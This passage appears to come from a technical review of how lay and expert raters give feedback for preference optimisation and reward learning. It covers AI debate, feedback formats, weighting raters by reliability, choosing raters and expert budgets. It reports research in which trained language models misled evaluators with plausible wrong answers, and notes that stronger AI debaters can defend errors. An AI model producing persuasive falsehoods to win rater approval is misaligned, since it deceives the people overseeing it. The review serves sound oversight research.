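The evaluators' error rates remain good evidence that skilled people in a hurry will accept wrong answers that sound right, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. The flaw is a useful warning for anyone who recruits lay raters. A reward model that isn't given the story can reward only what sounds plausible, as can a rater who judges a summary without having read the article.

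Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability. Nobody knows whether true experts would have resisted the trained model's answers, or whether people with less skill would have accepted even more of them.

### Debate as help for lay judges

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Ideally, each debater points out the other's mistakes, so the judge needs less expertise. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with judges who could not read the story they were asked about. Debate helped weaker judges, especially when the debaters were more persuasive. In later experiments without a hidden text, however, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

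Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review this history in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and report a larger test with 507 people from an online panel. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. About half the people began with a false general belief about their topic. Some people then saw two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate a specific claim, with three short turns each. Others heard from a single AI consultant, which argued for one answer, right or wrong.

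The share of judges who answered correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after a consultation. The rise after a debate was statistically significant, but part of it may reflect the low starting point, because judges who guessed after reading would also have risen to 50%. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged a debate and 80 a consultation. With groups of this size, 57.6% is not significantly different from guessing or from the 48.8% after a consultation.

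Combining these judges with those who read a debate before a group discussion gives better evidence. Together, they were right 61.3% of the time, clearly better than guessing but far below expert accuracy. Judges who reported at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of the judgements reached that level of confidence. An optimiser could use confidence ratings to give hesitant answers less weight.

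Votes weighted by confidence had the highest accuracy, at 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would reach about 65% by a simple majority, so the voting result is about what theory predicts. The result also depends on the debate, because the groups' votes were right less than half the time before they read one, and in that situation a larger panel does more harm.

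In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19 after a debate or a consultation. Debate helped most when judges already held mainstream scientific views. Among those judges, the ones who stayed wrong became on average 20 percentage points more confident after a consultation and about 10 points more confident after a debate.

AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but appeared to lower that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 78.9%. Newer models have since surpassed both judges and the debater. Stronger debaters may be better at explaining the truth, but also at defending errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability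 between the overseer and the overseen system. In all four games, success became less likely as the overseen system grew stronger.

Debate could help lay raters in PBO by giving them facts that the candidates don't show. A debater in the camphor task, for example, could point out that oxygen binds to copper. But reading two arguments before every comparison would take far longer than glancing at four photos, and nobody has tested whether the better answers would be worth the time.

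### How far the findings from PBO carry over

Noise has the same effect in reward learning as in PBO because both methods use the same formula. Doubling the noise requires about four times as many comparisons when two answers are close in quality. A company that already pays thousands of raters can often collect the extra comparisons, but a PBO run with one person and 80 candidates cannot. Lay raters' noise is therefore a weaker reason to prefer experts in reward learning than in PBO.

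Theory also suggests that experts are most useful late in a PBO run, when the candidates are nearly equal. Reward learning from a fixed dataset has no such stage. The 17 language models in Wang and colleagues' dataset were popular in August 2024, and the gaps between their answers may often have been easy to see. Current models make subtler mistakes that those raters never encountered. Experts are probably most valuable for new comparisons of the strongest models' answers, where errors are hardest to find.

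Even if one accepts its conclusion, the experiment with 60 people gives little reason to trust lay raters here, because medical advice, unlike a photo, may look equally good whether or not it is safe.

The limit on the harm from a shared bias also applies to language models, but is much less useful there. It depends on e, the largest gap between the rater's utility and the true one. For the red coat, e was small because the optimiser controlled only the saturation, within a fixed range. A language model can write an enormous variety of texts, so e has to cover answers unlike any the raters have seen, including false ones written to persuade them. A bias that hardly matters in the original comparisons could therefore become very harmful during training.

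Measurements can limit the damage, as they did in the fusion simulations. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, language models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. Developers can train models with tests for programs and for mathematics problems with known answers. Emotional support and legal advice have no equivalent test quick enough for training, so the choice of raters matters more there.

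## Trials of ways to collect feedback from mixed raters

Anyone who must use raters of mixed ability can change how the raters answer, how much each answer counts, who gets which question and what help the raters receive. Researchers have tested all four changes, though mostly on simulated raters. The largest test with people compared ways of answering.

### Six formats for the same judgement

Ou and colleagues wrote up their study of 360 people in 2022 but did not post the paper until October 2026. Each person optimised either news summaries or photos using one of six feedback formats, with 30 people per combination. In two of the formats, people rated one version at a time with a slider or picked the better of two. The other four formats showed four versions at once, and people rated each on its own slider, ranked them without ties, ranked them with ties allowed, or dragged them into the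 labelled regions described in the opening section. The dragging format also recorded distances. Every format had an "I don't know" option.

The single slider did worst. People took more rounds with it than with pairs or four sliders, and Ou and colleagues advise against it. They recommend rankings with distances for most purposes and pairs when decisions must be fast. The table compares these two formats using typical values implied by the published regression models.

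| | Text, pairs | Text, ranking with distances | Photos, pairs | Photos, ranking with distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per round | 40 | 67 | 7 | 22 |
| Rounds per session | 7.0 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Tied pairs per session | 1.8 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| "I don't know" answers per session | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Satisfaction (0 to 100) | 69 | 65 | 58 | 60 |
| "I gave clear feedback" (0 to 100) | 76 | 75 | 69 | 83 |

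Ranking four versions takes longer than comparing two, but a full ranking yields six comparisons instead of one. People spent about 11 seconds per pair on text and under four on photos, compared with 40 and seven seconds when they saw one pair at a time. The real gain is smaller, because some of the six results usually follow from the others and the optimiser discarded ties, which made up about one pair in six.

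How often people answered "I don't know" depended heavily on the format. In the text task, people who had to rank without ties gave this answer about seven times as often as people who ranked with distances. Many in the no-ties group probably used it to say that two summaries were equally good. A study that counts these answers to find out what lay raters can't judge should therefore offer a separate way to record a tie.

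Ou and colleagues prefer rankings with distances partly because the labels connect one round to the next. If a person labels one photo "good" in round three and another "excellent" in round nine, the program learns how the two compare, although the person never compared them directly. A plain ranking connects two rounds only if the same version appears in both. The advantage depends on people using the labels consistently, which the professional artists in the earlier 3D study did not do.

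The evidence that ranking with distances leads to better results is weak. Ou and colleagues report that it produced the highest learned utility in both tasks, but their regression supports this only for photos. For text, learned utility was 0.229 higher with pairs than with this format, and the two plain rankings did not differ significantly from it. Pairs and rankings also used different optimisers, so their utility scales may not be comparable.

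The study compared rankings with distances against the other five formats on ten measures of the final text or photo. Four of these 50 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The paper counts two of the four, on summary length, in favour of rankings with distances. But if the coefficients mean the same as elsewhere in the table, that format's summaries were almost a word longer than those from pairs or strict rankings, although the task was to make them short.

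The paper's figures on satisfaction also conflict. In the text, plain rankings of summaries have a higher average than pairs (74 against 64), but the regression puts rankings at 59 and pairs at 69. The best-supported benefits are that photo raters felt they had expressed themselves more clearly and gave fewer "I don't know" answers.

Most of the photo group called themselves novices or intermediates, so the advice is based mainly on feedback from people without professional skills. Ou and colleagues did not compare novices with experienced people within each format and left the role of expertise to future research. Nobody yet knows whether a better format narrows the gap between lay and expert raters or helps both equally.

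### Weighting answers by reliability

A program can also give some raters' answers more weight. In *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced Crowd-BT, a method that estimates the ranking and each rater's reliability together. It adds one number per rater, η, to the logistic formula. If p is the probability that the formula gives to A beating B, a rater picks A with probability

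ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p).

When η is 1, the rater follows the ordinary formula. When η is 0.5, the expression equals one half for any p, so the program ignores that rater's answers. When η is near 0, the rater usually picks the worse option, and the program reverses each answer.

Suppose three raters have each compared ten pairs for which an expert has supplied the right answers. They then compare A and B, which differ clearly in quality. The program starts with no information about which is better.

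| Rater | Right answers out of ten | η | Choice | Effect on the odds that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 0.9 | A | multiplied by 9 |
| Ben | 6 | 0.6 | B | multiplied by 0.67 |
| Carla | 1 | 0.1 | B | multiplied by 9 |

A majority vote would choose B. Crowd-BT multiplies the three effects and gets odds of 54 to 1 in favour of A, mainly because Carla is wrong so often that her vote for B is good evidence for A. Some raters answer wrongly on purpose, like the student in the mathematics study, and others may have misread the instructions. But ten test pairs are weak grounds for reversing a rater's answers, since about one random guesser in a hundred would also get nine or more wrong.

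Crowd-BT can work without test pairs. It first fits a ranking as if every rater were perfectly reliable, then adjusts each rater's η according to how well their answers match the ranking. It keeps refitting the ranking and adjusting η until the results settle. Chen and colleagues recommend starting this way if the average rater does better than guessing, and using test pairs if many raters do not.

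They also let the program choose the next pair and the next rater. Sometimes it tests a rater on a pair whose order has already been estimated with confidence, and sometimes it picks a pair whose order is still uncertain. On real data, this method reached 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the full labelling cost. However, an optimiser near the end of its run may need the fine distinctions that make up the missing 10%.

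This model doesn't fit a lay rater who misses small differences but never an obvious one. With η at 0.8, the model predicts a mistake on one pair in five, however large the difference between the two options. The rationality parameter β describes such a rater better, but one β is not enough for a mixed group. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), which is about choosing raters, cites a proof by Shirali and colleagues (2025) that no single logistic rater can represent a mixture of different ones.

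Shared bias is a more serious problem. In the red coat example, steady lay raters who like strong colours agree with one another on every pair and with a perfect expert on 82% of random pairs. If most raters are lay people, Crowd-BT fits the ranking to their answers and gives the expert the lowest reliability. Test pairs would correct η to 0.82 for the lay raters and 0.99 for the expert, but four lay raters who share the bias would still outweigh the expert, because the program treats their four identical mistakes as independent evidence.

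### Choosing whom to ask

Weighting answers can't recover money already spent on poor ones, so it may be better to choose the rater before asking. Barnett and colleagues chose the simulated rater whose next answer would be most useful, which sometimes meant choosing a noisier rater. Freedman and colleagues added rater fees and made the program plan several steps ahead. At each step, it either pays a rater to compare two items or earns utility by acting on what it has learned so far.

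In the first test, the program recommended conferences to a PhD student and could ask three simulated professors which kinds of paper were more relevant. It ran 25 times on each of 20 versions of the task. The program learned the relevance scores much more accurately and earned more reward when it could choose which professor to ask than when it got one at random. With random professors, it typically failed to find the best conference.

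Selection would help less with ordinary lay raters than this comparison suggests. The professors' rationality parameters were 0, 0.01 and 50. Even for the widest gap in the paper's example, the second professor picks the better kind of paper only 52% of the time. Two of every three random questions therefore went to someone who was practically guessing. Lay raters who are right 70% of the time would have wasted far fewer questions.

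The second experiment used realistic prices. The program had to find the better of two COVID-19 vaccines, and three kinds of test replaced the raters: a $1.20 symptom survey, a $42 antigen test and a $62 laboratory PCR test. The program found the better vaccine with few tests. A program that tested on a fixed schedule paid for too many. One that never tested earned slightly more, but couldn't tell which vaccine worked better.

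Price differences can hardly have influenced these choices, however. The paper says it multiplied the dollar prices by 0.05, but the costs it lists (0.006, 0.21 and 0.31) are a tenth of what that would give. Vaccinating one more person with the better vaccine earns 7.5, so if the listed costs are the ones used, the lost step was by far the main cost of any test, and the most expensive test cost only 4% more in total than the cheapest. The result is therefore little help in judging when an expert is worth ten times a lay rater's fee.

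Freedman and colleagues also show how to compare raters without knowing the size of any utility gap. Everyone answers the same pair many times, or several pairs with equal gaps. If a rater is right with probability p, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × gap,

and the gap cancels when one rater's figure is divided by another's. A rater who is right 90% of the time on that pair has a β about 2.6 times that of a rater who is right 70% of the time. In 100 simulations, the mean squared error of the estimates was 0.061, on a scale where the best rater scores 1. That is a typical error of about 0.25, which is good enough to pick out a near-guesser but not to separate two fairly similar raters.

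The method assumes that all raters share the same utility, so it can't detect a bias they have in common. Freedman and colleagues also warn that a biased estimate of reliability could lead the program to stop collecting feedback from certain groups, and so lose their point of view.

Many projects can now also choose an AI grader. Miranda and colleagues, who collected the MultiPref comparisons discussed earlier, built a router that sends each comparison either to people or to a language model. A reward model trained on the resulting mixture was better than one trained on either source alone.

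### Explanations and protection from bad advice

*Looping in the Human*, by Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2023), reports a trial in which battery researchers looked for the mixture of four materials that makes the electrolyte of a lithium-ion battery most conductive. The method, CoExBO, helps the researcher by offering two candidates in each round. One comes from an ordinary Bayesian optimiser, and the other from the same optimiser adjusted towards the researcher's earlier preferences. The researcher picks one of the two, and the program obtains its conductivity.

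Before choosing, the researcher sees how much each material contributes to a candidate's predicted conductivity, to the uncertainty and to the optimiser's score. Afterwards, the program estimates how likely the choice was to be right. Four researchers tried the method on a well-known mixture and on one that was new to all of them. With explanations, they chose the better candidate more often and the search went faster. The method also outperformed eight others, including manual search.

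This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from only four researchers, none of whom was a lay rater. Explanations might help lay raters more, since they have less knowledge of their own, but might also lead them to copy the optimiser. One of the four researchers relied heavily on its suggestions at first. An answer that merely repeats the optimiser's prediction adds no information, and the optimiser will become too confident if it counts that answer as independent evidence.

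CoExBO limits the damage from bad advice by reducing the influence of the rater's preferences over time. Under the settings in the paper, their share in the adjusted prediction at step t can't exceed

1 / (1 + 0.01t²),

which is 50% at step 10, 20% at step 20 and 4% at step 50. Adachi and colleagues proved that the regret of the adjusted rule eventually matches that of the ordinary optimiser, even if the rater gives deliberately bad answers. They call this a no-harm guarantee.

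The guarantee is weaker than its name suggests because it covers only the long run. Adachi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do worse than the ordinary optimiser in the short term, and a laboratory that can run only 20 experiments may never reach the point where the guarantee applies. The guarantee also depends on measuring every chosen candidate, so it doesn't cover searches like the photo task, where the rater's answers are the only data.

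### A budget with experts at ten times the price

Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016) treat the choice of which comparison to buy next as a decision problem in its own right in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*. Before making that choice, a project usually has to decide what kind of raters to hire. Suppose a lay answer costs $1 and an expert answer costs $10. On pairs where the expert is right 90% of the time and the lay rater 70%, one expert answer carries about as much information as five lay answers. The five lay answers cost half as much, so lay raters would be the better buy at any budget if noise were the only difference between them and experts.

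Experts are better value if lay raters are right on fewer than about 63.5% of these pairs. Researchers can measure accuracy without an answer key by asking each rater the same questions twice. A rater who is right with probability p, and whose errors are independent, gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 82% for the expert, 58% for the lay rater and 54% for a lay rater at the 63.5% threshold. About 25 repeated pairs are usually enough to tell 82% from 58%, but telling 58% from 54% takes about 800, which makes sense only for a large project. The repeats should be far enough apart that people don't remember their first answer.

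Asking lay raters more questions can't reveal a bias they all share. Suppose we are setting the saturation of the red coat, and lay raters prefer a value 0.1 too high. As in the theory section, the random error is 0.5 after one lay answer and about 0.22 after one expert answer, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. The table shows the typical error in the final setting, assuming the experts have no bias. In the mix, 80% of the money goes to lay raters, and the expert answers are used to estimate the lay raters' average bias, which is then subtracted.

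| Job | Lay bias | Lay raters only | Experts only | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coat, $10 | 0.1 | **0.19** | 0.22 | – |
| One coat, $100 | 0.1 | 0.11 | **0.07** | 0.16 |
| One coat, $100 | 0.02 | **0.05** | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| One coat, $1,000 | 0.02 | 0.025 | **0.022** | 0.05 |
| 50 coats, $100 each | 0.1 for every coat | 0.11 | 0.07 | **0.06** |
| 50 coats, $100 each | 0.1 on average, varying by 0.05 | 0.12 | **0.07** | 0.08 |

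Lay raters are the better choice when the budget or the bias is small. Experts are better when the budget exceeds $25 per coat at a bias of 0.1, or $625 per coat at a bias of 0.02.

The mix is a poor choice for a single coat. Subtracting the estimated bias replaces the lay estimate with the experts' estimate, so the $80 spent on lay answers is wasted. For 50 coats, the mix provides 80 lay answers and two expert answers per coat. If the lay raters have the same bias every time, all 100 expert answers help to estimate it, which improves the estimate for every coat. This advantage disappears if the bias varies by more than about 0.04 from coat to coat, as it might if people like strong reds more than strong greens.

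The experts must also be judging what the optimiser is meant to improve. If the aim were a patient's own comfort, for example, using prosthetists' answers to correct the patient's settings would make those settings worse.

A project can check lay raters for a shared bias before spending most of its budget. Getting one expert answer on each of 25 coats costs $250 and, once the lay estimates for those coats are fairly precise, measures the average bias to within about 0.05. That would probably reveal a bias of 0.1. It would miss a bias of 0.02, but lay raters with a bias that small are still the better choice at $100 per coat.
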